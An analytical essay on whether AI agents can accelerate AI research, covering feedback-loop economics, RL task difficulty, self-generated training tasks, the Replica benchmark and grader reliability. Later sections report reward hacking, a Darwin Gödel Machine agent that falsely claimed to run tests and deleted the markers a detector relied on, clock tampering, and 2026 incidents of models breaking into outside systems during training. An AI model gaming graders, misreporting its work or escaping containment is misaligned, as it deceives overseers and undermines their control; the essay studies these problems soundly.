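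| Cost of the step agents improve | Total cost | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1x |
| 25 | 75 | 1.33x |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.6x |
| 5 | 55 | 1.82x |
| 0 | 50 | 2x |

If two steps each cost 50, halving the cost of one raises overall efficiency by 33 percent, and halving it again raises efficiency by another 20 percent. Making that step free only doubles the original efficiency, because the other step still costs 50.

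The feedback loop weakens as these gains accumulate. At the start, the improved step makes up half of the cost, so a 1 percent efficiency gain in that step raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 percent. Once the step's cost has fallen from 50 to 5, the same gain raises overall efficiency by only about 0.09 percent. This elasticity is one of the factors in the loop's product, so if the product was 1.5 at the start and nothing else changed, it would now be about 0.27, far below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. A company in the middle of such a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

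Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results take few resources to check, such as making inference faster or getting better performance out of a finished model. They expect smaller gains in architecture design, where checking an idea takes many more resources. If they are right, the first spurts of progress will come from agents making existing models cheaper to run, and will fade unless agents also learn to help with design.

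### Whether better models open up new problems

People who expect the acceleration to continue can accept most of this, but would reply that each new model can solve problems its predecessors could not. If new models arrive often enough, a series of one-time jumps could look much like a steady acceleration.

Widening the range of tasks that AI can do speeds up research more than making it faster at tasks it already does. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, a model that does half the work instantly can at most double the speed of research. The limit rises to four times if it does three-quarters of the work instantly, and to ten times at 90 percent.

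There is good evidence that AI's range is widening. OpenAI's agents finished far more of the longer tasks in October than in March, though changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. In Anthropic's test, AI judgement improved over a shorter period. Cunningham and colleagues add that an agent working on narrow benchmarks might stumble on a much more general method, such as one that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

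Being able to solve a wider range of research problems is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though. The improvements that today's agents find must also make the next model more capable, so that each spurt of progress helps cause another. If the next model is more capable mainly because the company bought more chips and its researchers had a good idea, the spurts will stop when those outside inputs stop growing. GPT-6.2 Astra provides a little evidence that agents' work improves the next model, since one researcher credited Codex with key insights, but most of Astra's central ideas came from people.

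Anthropic says that progress could level off if more compute and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that further progress would then take a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. The company thinks this scenario is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. But its compute and staff were also growing, which could have hidden that the research was getting harder.

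### Measuring what is left

A direct test would be to let one model work on a training program until further spending brings no more gains, and then give the improved program to the next model. If successive models each cut the remaining training time by 10 percent, better models are finding new improvements as fast as the old ones run out. If they cut it by 10, 4 and then 1 percent, that program has little room left for improvement. Researchers would have to repeat the test on many programs, because any one program may be close to its limit.

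METR could also measure each new model's expenditure horizon twice, starting once from the same old version of the NanoGPT program and once from the current record. A rising horizon from the old version would show that models are becoming more capable. A rise from the current record would also show that they are finding improvements everyone before them had missed. METR could track the cost of a further 1 percent gain as well. If that cost rises for people but falls for agents, new models are more than making up for the growing difficulty.

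The NanoGPT speedrun is a small problem, so the most useful measurements would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how much progress agents, people and mixed teams make on real training problems for each extra dollar, and on which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI help. If the gains stay concentrated in inference code while the cost of everything else hardly changes, a company is probably in a growth spurt. If the gains spread to the design of architectures and training methods, the supply of improvements within agents' reach is probably growing.

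Companies would need to compare these gains with what they spent to get them. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though they don't establish how much came from AI. If a company doubles its research effort but finds improvements at the same rate as before, improvements are getting harder to find, even though its models are still improving steadily.

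## Why training needs tasks of the right difficulty

Making a training program faster is one way to get a better model. Another is reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models on tasks such as programming. A model that improves at those tasks can become a better research agent, but it learns only from tasks that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. As it improves, more of its old tasks become too easy, so a feedback loop that relies on reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of harder ones.

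### Why identical results teach nothing

In a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then makes the model more likely to do what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to do what it did in attempts that scored below it.

Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change.

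For a task with pass rate p, all n attempts succeed with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed result is therefore:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 attempts, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 81% | 10 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |

Repeated attempts at a task are as unlikely to produce a mix of successes and failures when the pass rate is 99 percent as when it is 1 percent. A company loses little by dropping tasks that its model almost always solves, but tasks that the model almost never solves are harder to give up because they require abilities the model still lacks.

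These figures are for a grader that reports only success or failure. If the grader gives partial credit, or the training method uses error messages, as SDPO does, a model can learn something even when every attempt fails.

### What a success costs

More attempts per task make a mixed result more likely, but they don't change the average number of attempts needed for a success, which is 1,000 for a task with a pass rate of 0.1 percent. Going from 16 to 512 attempts at such a task raises the chance of a mixed result from 1.6 to 40 percent. With the same compute, the company could have made 16 attempts at each of 32 such tasks and expected about 0.5 mixed results.

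That may be practical for maths problems, where an attempt is only a few pages of text, but an attempt at a research task may need its own training run. In its rediscovery test, Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to find a better post-training method. A model with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt would need an average of 300,000 GPU-hours to succeed once. By comparison, the largest training run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 GPU-hours, during which a model made millions of attempts at maths problems.

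Rare successes are also hard to tell from luck. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts at a research task really succeed, and that 5 percent of the failures look like successes because scores vary from run to run. About five out of six apparent successes would be false, and training on them would mostly reward luck.

Splitting a long task into shorter ones can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn it. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it practises the steps separately, about half of its attempts succeed, which is ideal for learning. Once it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole task in about 11 percent of attempts. This works only if someone can score each step separately, which is often difficult in research.

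### Where more training stops helping

In all, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate rises during reinforcement learning. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they found an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's recommended training recipe. With that value, the model makes 80 percent of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 94 percent by four times C_mid, so even a large increase in compute after that adds little.

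When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their largest run, it closely matched the second half. ScaleRL's ceiling was a pass rate of about 61 percent on maths problems the model had not trained on.

But letting the model write longer solutions raised the ceiling, as did using a larger model, which overtook the smaller one with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the idea that gains can build on each other, since a better starting model gets more from the same training.

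It is less clear how much a company gains by choosing better tasks from a fixed collection. Khatri and colleagues tried leaving out groups of attempts that all had the same score, and permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90 percent of the time. Each change raised the ceiling when added to a simpler recipe. But removing components one at a time from the finished recipe barely changed the ceiling and mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Better task selection therefore saves compute more reliably than it raises the ceiling.

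In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find out how best to divide compute between more attempts per problem, more problems at a time and more rounds of training. They compared easy problems, which had pass rates of 30 to 60 percent, and hard problems, which the untrained model solved at most once in 16 attempts.

On both sets, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. For the easy set, it levelled off at 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. It levelled off at a lower number for the hard set, where 512 attempts gave worse final results than fewer did. Although hard problems need more attempts to produce a success, many of the extra attempts went to problems on which the model learned nothing. The model did better with more rounds of training on the hard problems it already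 solved occasionally.

With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the model began to overfit, improving on those problems but not on new ones, and extra attempts stopped helping sooner.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model only on problems that it had failed 128 times in a row, and it became much worse at easier ones. Using problems with pass rates of 30 to 60 percent for half of the training set largely prevented this decline, but slightly reduced performance on the hard problems. Adding problems with pass rates of 60 to 90 percent didn't help and sometimes hurt.

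Both studies used small models and mostly maths problems, so the exact numbers will not carry over to frontier models that do research. The ceilings also apply to a fixed set of problems. A company that keeps adding suitable tasks might continue to make progress, so it matters whether models can write their own tasks.

### Tasks from a second agent

Researchers were working on automatic task design before today's language models existed. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained an agent to navigate mazes. Randomly placed walls rarely make an interesting maze, and a second AI rewarded for making the agent fail learns to build mazes with no route to the goal.

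Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The maze builder's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's. The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both agents fail, or for a trivial one, which both solve. It does best with mazes that the second agent can solve but the first cannot yet. As the first agent improves, the builder has to make harder mazes. Agents trained this way did better on complicated new mazes than those trained by either of the simpler methods.

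The second agent shows that a maze is solvable, but the builder gets no reward for a solvable maze if neither agent can solve it. Success was also easy to check, because an agent either reaches the goal or doesn't.

### Absolute Zero and an outside check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. One model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. For example, it might be given a program and an output and have to find an input that produces that output.

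Python runs each proposed program to check that it works and gives the same output twice, and later checks the solver's answer. The proposer gets no reward if the solver's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the pass rate. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. This rewards the proposer most for writing tasks that the solver can only just manage.

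Average scores on coding and maths benchmarks rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Its maths score rose by 15.2 points even though this training used only programming tasks.

The models had already learned from large amounts of human-written text and code before this training, which Zhao and colleagues describe as learning without external data. Absolute Zero still shows that a model can write useful tasks without knowing the answers. The proposer supplies a program and an input, and running the program in Python produces the output, even if the model would struggle to predict it.

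### R-Zero and the decline in answer quality

Most fields have no equivalent of running a program to get the right answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without such a check. They started with two copies of the same model: a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. They treated the Solver's most common answer to each question as the correct one.

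The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers to a question match the most common one, and it loses reward for writing many similar questions. After training, it writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the most common one. This removes questions that are too easy or too hard, and many that are badly worded. The Solver then trains on the remaining questions, and the next round begins.

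The paper and the *R-Zero* project page give these results:

| Round | Maths score, 4-billion-parameter model | Maths score, 8-billion-parameter model | Answers judged correct, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The smaller model made about 85 percent of its total gain in the first round. It then improved by less than a point per round and got worse in the fourth. A self-sustaining loop would show a very different pattern.

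The last column gives the share of the system's answers that a Gemini model judged correct. GPT-4o judged more of them correct, 79 percent in the first round and 63 percent in the third, but the decline was steep under both judges. The Challenger had succeeded in writing harder questions, since the Solver from the first round got 59 percent of that round's questions right but only 47 percent of the third round's.

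The decline comes partly from how R-Zero measures difficulty. It favours questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and the most common answer to those questions is more likely to be wrong. Wrong answers can't explain the whole decline, though. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71 percent of its answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until about 49 percent were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on its own output may also damage it in other ways.

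R-Zero may be more useful as a supplement to human-written problems than as a replacement. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled data scored 2.35 points higher than the same model trained on the labelled data alone.

### What the 2026 successors changed

Work in 2026 has focused on why such loops stall. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the filter that decides which tasks enter training from the reward for solving them. Earlier systems had mixed the two. In controlled experiments, mostly on predicting the output of programs, the filter mattered more than the reward for keeping training stable.

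They also found that better tasks can make training worse. When the solver earned its reward by agreeing with itself, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to correct answers than if it did not. Such a solver can get full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and clean, well-formed tasks helped it start doing so sooner.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports a similar limit. When the reward comes from a model's internal signals, such as its confidence, performance rises and then falls. Training kept improving the model when the reward came from checking answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve.

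Rewarding the proposer for difficulty alone can also produce tasks that train the solver poorly. In a Stanford student project (*CS224R Final Report*), a proposer trained to write arithmetic puzzles settled on a single hard level of difficulty, and the solver got 40.5 percent of test puzzles right, compared with 59 percent without the proposer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) finds more generally that most systems judge a task only by its pass rate, and that the quality of the tasks then declines and learning plateaus. A long, convoluted problem can have the right pass rate without helping the solver learn anything useful.

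*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to fix this by rewarding the proposer for tasks that would help the solver learn a chosen set of skills. It calculates how training on a task with a verified solution would change the solver's parameters, and compares this with the change that would improve the solver's performance on those skills. For programming, it defines the skills with a fixed set of outside problems and their solutions. The model can write its own exercises, but someone still has to provide examples of what it should learn.

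Other projects have extended the approach beyond maths and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a proposer and a solver to train a search agent without human-written questions, and bases the answers on real search results. *SCOPE* (2026) covers open-ended tasks based on documents. A judge model rejects unsuitable tasks, writes marking criteria from the source document and scores the solver's answers. The judge is a fixed copy of the original model, so it cannot drift along with the solver. But if the solver becomes much better than the judge, the judge may be unable to recognise further improvements.

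### How far a stronger model could supply itself

There is good reason to think stronger models will be able to write more of their own training tasks. In the Absolute Zero experiments, larger models gained more, and the tasks they wrote could be harder than any they could solve reliably. A stronger model also makes existing hard tasks more useful. If its pass rate on a task rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, each success costs a tenth as much, so a company could start training on tasks that were previously too expensive.

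The counterargument is that a hard task is useful only if something can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That check must be more reliable than the model's own attempts, though the model doesn't need to be able to produce the answer itself. Without such a check, R-Zero's answers got worse as its questions got harder. Larger models peaked later, the 0.6-billion-parameter model after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three, but every size tested eventually declined. These models were very small by current standards, so a frontier model might go many more rounds before declining.

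AI research includes tasks on both sides of this divide. A model could write thousands of exercises in speeding up kernels, and a computer can check the answers quickly. It could also write debugging exercises by breaking a working program and keeping the original as the answer. Good exercises in designing architectures or choosing research projects would be much harder to write, because checking a single answer could take a large training run or months of work.

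## Building training environments and graders

To train a model to do research, a company needs realistic research tasks and a grader that can tell good work from bad. In August 2026, the AI company Inherent introduced Replica, a set of such tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) explains in unusual detail how Replica was built and used to train a research agent named Faraday.

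### Replica and its judge

Replica has 310 tasks taken from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and AI for science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has to redo the experiment and draw the figure in 60 minutes, with internet access and one-seventh of an NVIDIA H200 chip. If the original experiment was too large for these limits, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim.

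Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a summary of the work posted on the company's website, points out that papers describe what worked and leave out the failures that came before it. An agent replicating a paper has to recover some of that missing knowledge by experimenting. But the paper supplies the question, the method and the claim, so Replica doesn't train an agent to decide what is worth investigating.

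An automated process generated all the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the figures and their captions, and the process then cut the figures out of the papers. Inherent's staff checked every task by hand and discarded the bad ones, such as those where part of the figure was still visible.

The grader took more thought. An agent can draw a convincing figure from made-up data, and an honest small experiment may produce a figure that looks quite different from the original. Falck and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric, or marking guide, for each task. Every rubric covers five things:

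- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

Claude wrote the rubrics without seeing the original figures, so that it wouldn't focus on details such as the range of an axis. The agent never sees the rubric. GPT-5.5 is the judge, and has ten minutes to read the agent's code and log and compare the two figures. It can also rerun the code in that time.

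### How Faraday learned and what it can do

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It can run commands itself or hand programming work to OpenAI's Codex, much as a human researcher would. Falck and colleagues trained it with a version of GRPO on the 242 tasks that came from machine-learning papers. For each update, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks.

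Hour-long tasks make this kind of training harder in two ways. The judge may score the same attempt differently each time, so the researchers averaged three judgements. Ordinary GRPO also gives every step of an attempt equal weight, even if one decision determined the result. The judge therefore estimated how much each step had contributed, and the training program adjusted the model more strongly for the steps that mattered most.

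Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. Faraday beat both on 73 percent of the tasks it had trained on, and on 60 percent of 68 tasks from AI-for-science papers, which it had not trained on. The 60 percent figure is the fairer one, and it is well above the one-third expected if all three agents were equally good. The margins were modest, though. On the AI-for-science tasks, Faraday's average score was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's.

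Faraday used GPT-5.5 to write code, so the result shows that GPT-5.5 replicates papers better when a small, specially trained model directs it, not that a small model can do research better than GPT-5.5. The training clearly mattered, because the same small model with the same tools was the weakest of all the agents before training. GPT-5.5 scored hardly any higher after 24 rounds in which Claude rewrote its prompt using the judge's feedback, so better instructions were not enough to close the gap.

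For example, one task used the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The missing figure showed whether the improvements carried over to other models and programming languages. Faraday ran a small version of the search and tested the best agent it found. The competing agent skipped the search and wrote an "improved" agent by hand, so its figure could not show whether the search worked.

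### How far to trust the judge

Falck and colleagues paid 20 researchers to rank agents' attempts, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, it converts easily into the chance that two rankings put a random pair of attempts in the same order:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Chance of the same order |
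|---|---|---|
| Judge and the same judge again | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person and another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge without rubrics and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. The researchers used the tasks on which their judge and the simpler judge disagreed most, so agreement with experts is probably higher on ordinary tasks. The judge's judgments are still much more consistent with each other than with those of experts. Consistency makes training more stable, but a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing will train the model to do it.

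This matters for the comparison with Claude and GPT-5.5 because Faraday had plenty of opportunity to learn what the judge scores highly. By the end of training, the judge had scored roughly 37,000 of its attempts. In a separate study of 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred Faraday, people preferred it to both competitors in 29. That is reassuring, but people disagreed with the judge in the other 12, more than a quarter of the cases. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

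### Tasks that take 20,000 GPU-hours

A task that fits into an hour on a seventh of a chip can't teach an agent everything about training large models. OpenRSI, a research community, is building a benchmark of much larger tasks with partners at universities and companies. Each task in its OpenRSI Index starts from a real, open project in model development. Agents try to improve on the recipe that people used, and a fixed program measures how far they get. The index is still an early preview with three sample tasks, which may change:

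| Sample task | Subject | H100-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPIC Leaderboard | Image generation, with 10 million training images | 5,815 |
| Marin-Scaling-Ladder | Designing an optimiser for pretraining | 18,432 |
| Qwen-122B-RL-Merge | Post-training with artificial tasks in five domains | 20,864 |

In the Marin task, an agent has to find a better optimiser, the part of a training program that determines how to adjust the model after each batch of data. The task has a ladder of six models, from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters. According to OpenRSI, training the three smallest takes about 76 GPU-hours in total, and training the largest takes about 2,900. An agent can test ideas on the small models using little compute, then check whether they still work on the largest. AI companies do much of their research this way.

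These tasks are suitable for testing agents but require far too much compute for training them the way Inherent trained Faraday. Eight attempts at the Qwen task would use about 167,000 GPU-hours. The experiments in all of Faraday's roughly 37,000 practice attempts used at most about 5,300 GPU-hours, not counting the chips that ran the language models. Any company training agents on research will have to rely mostly on small tasks and hope that the skills carry over to big ones.

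A little evidence suggests that they do. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 eight larger replication tasks, with resources similar to those used for the original papers. Faraday did better on five. Eight tasks are too few to settle the question, and nobody has checked whether the judge is reliable on work of that size.

### Why graders are the weak point

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever the grader rewards. If a model can score well without doing the task, it is likely to find a way over thousands of attempts, and training will then reinforce that behavior.

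Cheating also becomes a bigger problem as tasks get harder. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the grader in one attempt out of 100. If it solves 20 percent of its tasks honestly, about one reward in 21 goes to cheating. If it solves only 1 percent honestly, half the rewards go to cheating, and if it solves 0.1 percent, about 91 percent do. The hard tasks that a company needs for its best models therefore require the most reliable graders.

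How cheating is scored can greatly change the results of tests on finished models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours if attempts that cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust, but the 25-fold difference between them came only from how the cheating was scored. A training program that couldn't detect the cheating would have rewarded it like any other success.

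The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a simpler example. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. To discourage this, the researchers scored agents with a program that checked for false claims, using markers that the agents' code left in the log whenever they used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that left the markers, which disabled the detector without solving the problem.

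Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may leave less room for this kind of trick than a fixed test does, because it gives the model no single target to aim at. They saw Faraday take fewer shortcuts than its competitors. But Replica's judge is a fixed model, and its rubrics always cover the same five things, so a model that trained for longer might still learn to exploit it. The researchers say it remains to be seen whether their approach reduces reward hacking at larger scale.

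### What hidden tests can and cannot catch

The usual defence is to hide some tests, as AIDE² did with the score it used to choose which rewrites to keep. Hidden tests catch an agent that has only memorised the answers to the visible ones.

Hidden tests catch cheating only when they don't share the flaw that the agent exploits. Suppose an agent has to make a program faster. If it stores the answers to the visible examples and looks them up, new examples will expose the trick. But if it tampers with the clock that measures the running time, the program will look fast on the hidden examples too.

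Hidden scores also become less trustworthy the more often a system uses them to choose between versions. AIDE² considered 99 rewrites and kept seven. If none of the rewrites had made a real difference, about four would probably still have set a new record by luck, assuming that scores varied at random and the system measured each rewrite once. Better evidence of real progress is that the final agent also did well on benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. A company that trains continuously would need a steady supply of unused tests.

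People can look for cheating that no test anticipated, but their time is limited. OpenAI's recent work in mathematics suggests how much checking AI-written research can require. On 6 October 2026, the company released a large collection of AI-written results, with computer-checkable formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and its consequences, and revised 14 others. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields to check, so a mistaken conclusion about how to train a model could go unnoticed for much longer.

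### Can AI build the environments?

If AI could build good environments by itself, a better model could produce better training material for its successor. Current agents still need a lot of help with this. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help in 29 percent of tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments, according to the press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) dates such task-by-task estimates to between 1 August and 18 October.

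A low success rate is a bigger problem here than in writing inference code, which researchers can test quickly. An environment may run without errors and still have a task that nobody can solve, or a grader that accepts wrong answers. If agents built 100 environments, 29 of them good, and reviewers let through a tenth of the bad ones, the company would end up with 36 environments, about one in five of them faulty.

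The most convincing test of an environment is to train a model in it and see whether the model improves at other tasks. That takes a training run for each environment or batch, so testing environments can cost far more than building them. OpenRSI's Qwen task could become a useful measure of how well agents build environments if it requires them to write the artificial tasks themselves.

Replica suggests that the 29 percent figure may understate what people and AI can do together. Gemini found the figures, Claude wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.5 did the judging. People designed the process, chose the papers and inspected each task, which is much less work than writing 310 tasks from scratch. The process could produce many more tasks from other papers, but it relies on results that human researchers have already published, so it would be harder to apply to questions that nobody has answered.

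### What environments cost

Little reliable information is available on how much AI companies spend on environments. Cunningham and colleagues list how AI companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and agents among the most important things outsiders don't know.

There is a commercial market for training environments. Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made environments and training data that companies can license within weeks. Its experts write tasks that the best current models still fail, including some that need 50 to 100 tool calls. These are a seller's claims, and the page gives no prices. Buying ready-made tasks saves time, but the tasks become less useful as models learn to solve them.

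Checking a judge against human opinion is one of the less obvious costs. For Replica, Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 for each task they ranked, plus bonuses. They collected 117 rankings, which would come to around £17,500 before bonuses if each ranking counted as one task. That is a small sum for an AI company, but the same check would cost much more for month-long research projects, where an expert might need days to assess a single attempt.

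Grading also takes a lot of machine time. Each hour-long attempt by Faraday needed three judgements of up to ten minutes, so the grading could take half as long as the work. A company could save money by using a quicker grader, at the risk of rewarding more bad work.

### How much of AI progress comes from data

Environments may matter even more than their cost suggests. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data. A company that trains on better documents or tasks needs less compute to reach a given score, so it seems to have found a better algorithm even if its training program hasn't changed.

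If Millidge is right, agents that only make training code faster are working on the less important part of the problem, and their weakness at building environments could hold back the whole feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite his work as one reason to think a shortage of good data could slow AI progress. They also cite an opposing argument by Ho and colleagues (2024), that most algorithmic progress works like giving the model more data. If better algorithms can replace extra data, a shortage of data is less likely to stop progress.

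Gundlach and colleagues' study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023 also counts against the strongest version of Millidge's claim. They attributed all but a factor of about 6.5 of the estimated efficiency gain to changes in model design and training. That remaining factor includes the effects of everything else, including cleaner data, and is less than a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

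But their figures stop in 2023 and don't cover reinforcement learning, where the tasks and graders largely determine what a model learns. Millidge's argument is more plausible for the years since then. A company could test it by training the same model twice, once with its old program on new data and once with its new program on old data, and comparing the gains.

### Skills that are cheap to check

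Because reinforcement learning depends on graders, models may improve fastest at work that is easy for a computer to check. A computer can time a kernel in seconds, but it can't easily tell whether a business strategy was wise or a patient got good advice. AI research contains a lot of such easily checked work, so AI could become much better at parts of AI research while improving more slowly at most other jobs.

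Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a difference between narrow capabilities, which are the skills needed to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, the feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. Suppose that, measured on a common scale, AI's research skill doubles each year while its other skills grow 25% a year. After three years, AI would be eight times as good at research but only about twice as good at everything else.

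A company in this position could see rapid progress on its internal benchmarks while its customers noticed little change. That would also weaken the slower loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. The effect might be small for companies that sell mainly to programmers, because programming is useful in AI research and easy to sell.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the skills could also be too narrow to keep the research accelerating if AI gets very good at certain kinds of optimisation but not at other algorithmic improvements.

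The strongest measurement of faster progress so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but it is based on clearly defined tasks. The Rundown AI notes that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, let alone other kinds of work.

### The case for spillover

At least some of the gains will probably spread to other fields. Research involves planning, debugging and interpreting evidence, which are useful in many other jobs. More efficient pretraining improves a model's knowledge and reasoning in general. Agents that get better at AI research could also help build environments and graders for other fields, so that skills that take a lot of effort to check today would become easier to train.

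Training results provide some support. Absolute Zero, in which a model wrote its own programming exercises, improved the model's mathematics without training it on mathematics. Faraday trained only on machine-learning papers but also got better at replicating research in fields such as chemistry and materials science. Falck and colleagues then changed either the dataset or the claim in existing papers to create tasks that called for unpublished experiments. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of 20 such tasks, although the researchers had never checked the judge against people on tasks of this kind.

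However, these examples all involve fairly similar work. Mathematics and programming both depend on exact reasoning, and Faraday's science tasks had the same format and judge as its training tasks. Faraday shows that research skills can spread to new subjects, but not that they make a model better at managing a project or advising a client. Scale also sells recordings of professionals using office software, which suggests that companies can't count on research training to teach those skills.

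I think partial spillover is the most likely outcome. Better pretraining will probably bring some broad improvement, while skills that depend on judgement or on other people will need their own training environments.

### Containing agents during training

Realistic research environments are also risky to run because they give a capable model hours of computing time, a command line and often internet access. During 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems in a series of security incidents.

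Both companies interrupted training as a result. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning while it improved its security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI later stopped training its most capable systems for a time and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, as Bloomberg (2026) reported in November.

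Pauses like these delay a feedback loop, and the precautions that follow continue to use compute. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), relaying OpenAI's account, reports that monitoring can use about 20 percent as much inference compute as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored everything at that rate would have to run about 17 percent fewer attempts.

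Working offline also changes what an agent can learn from an environment. Human researchers often look up papers, download datasets and install software. An agent without internet access needs local copies of all of these, and someone has to guess which ones it will need. Offline training does make it harder to cheat by looking up answers. Replica's agents had internet access and worked on well-known papers, so they could have searched for the missing figures, and the judge had to notice if they did.
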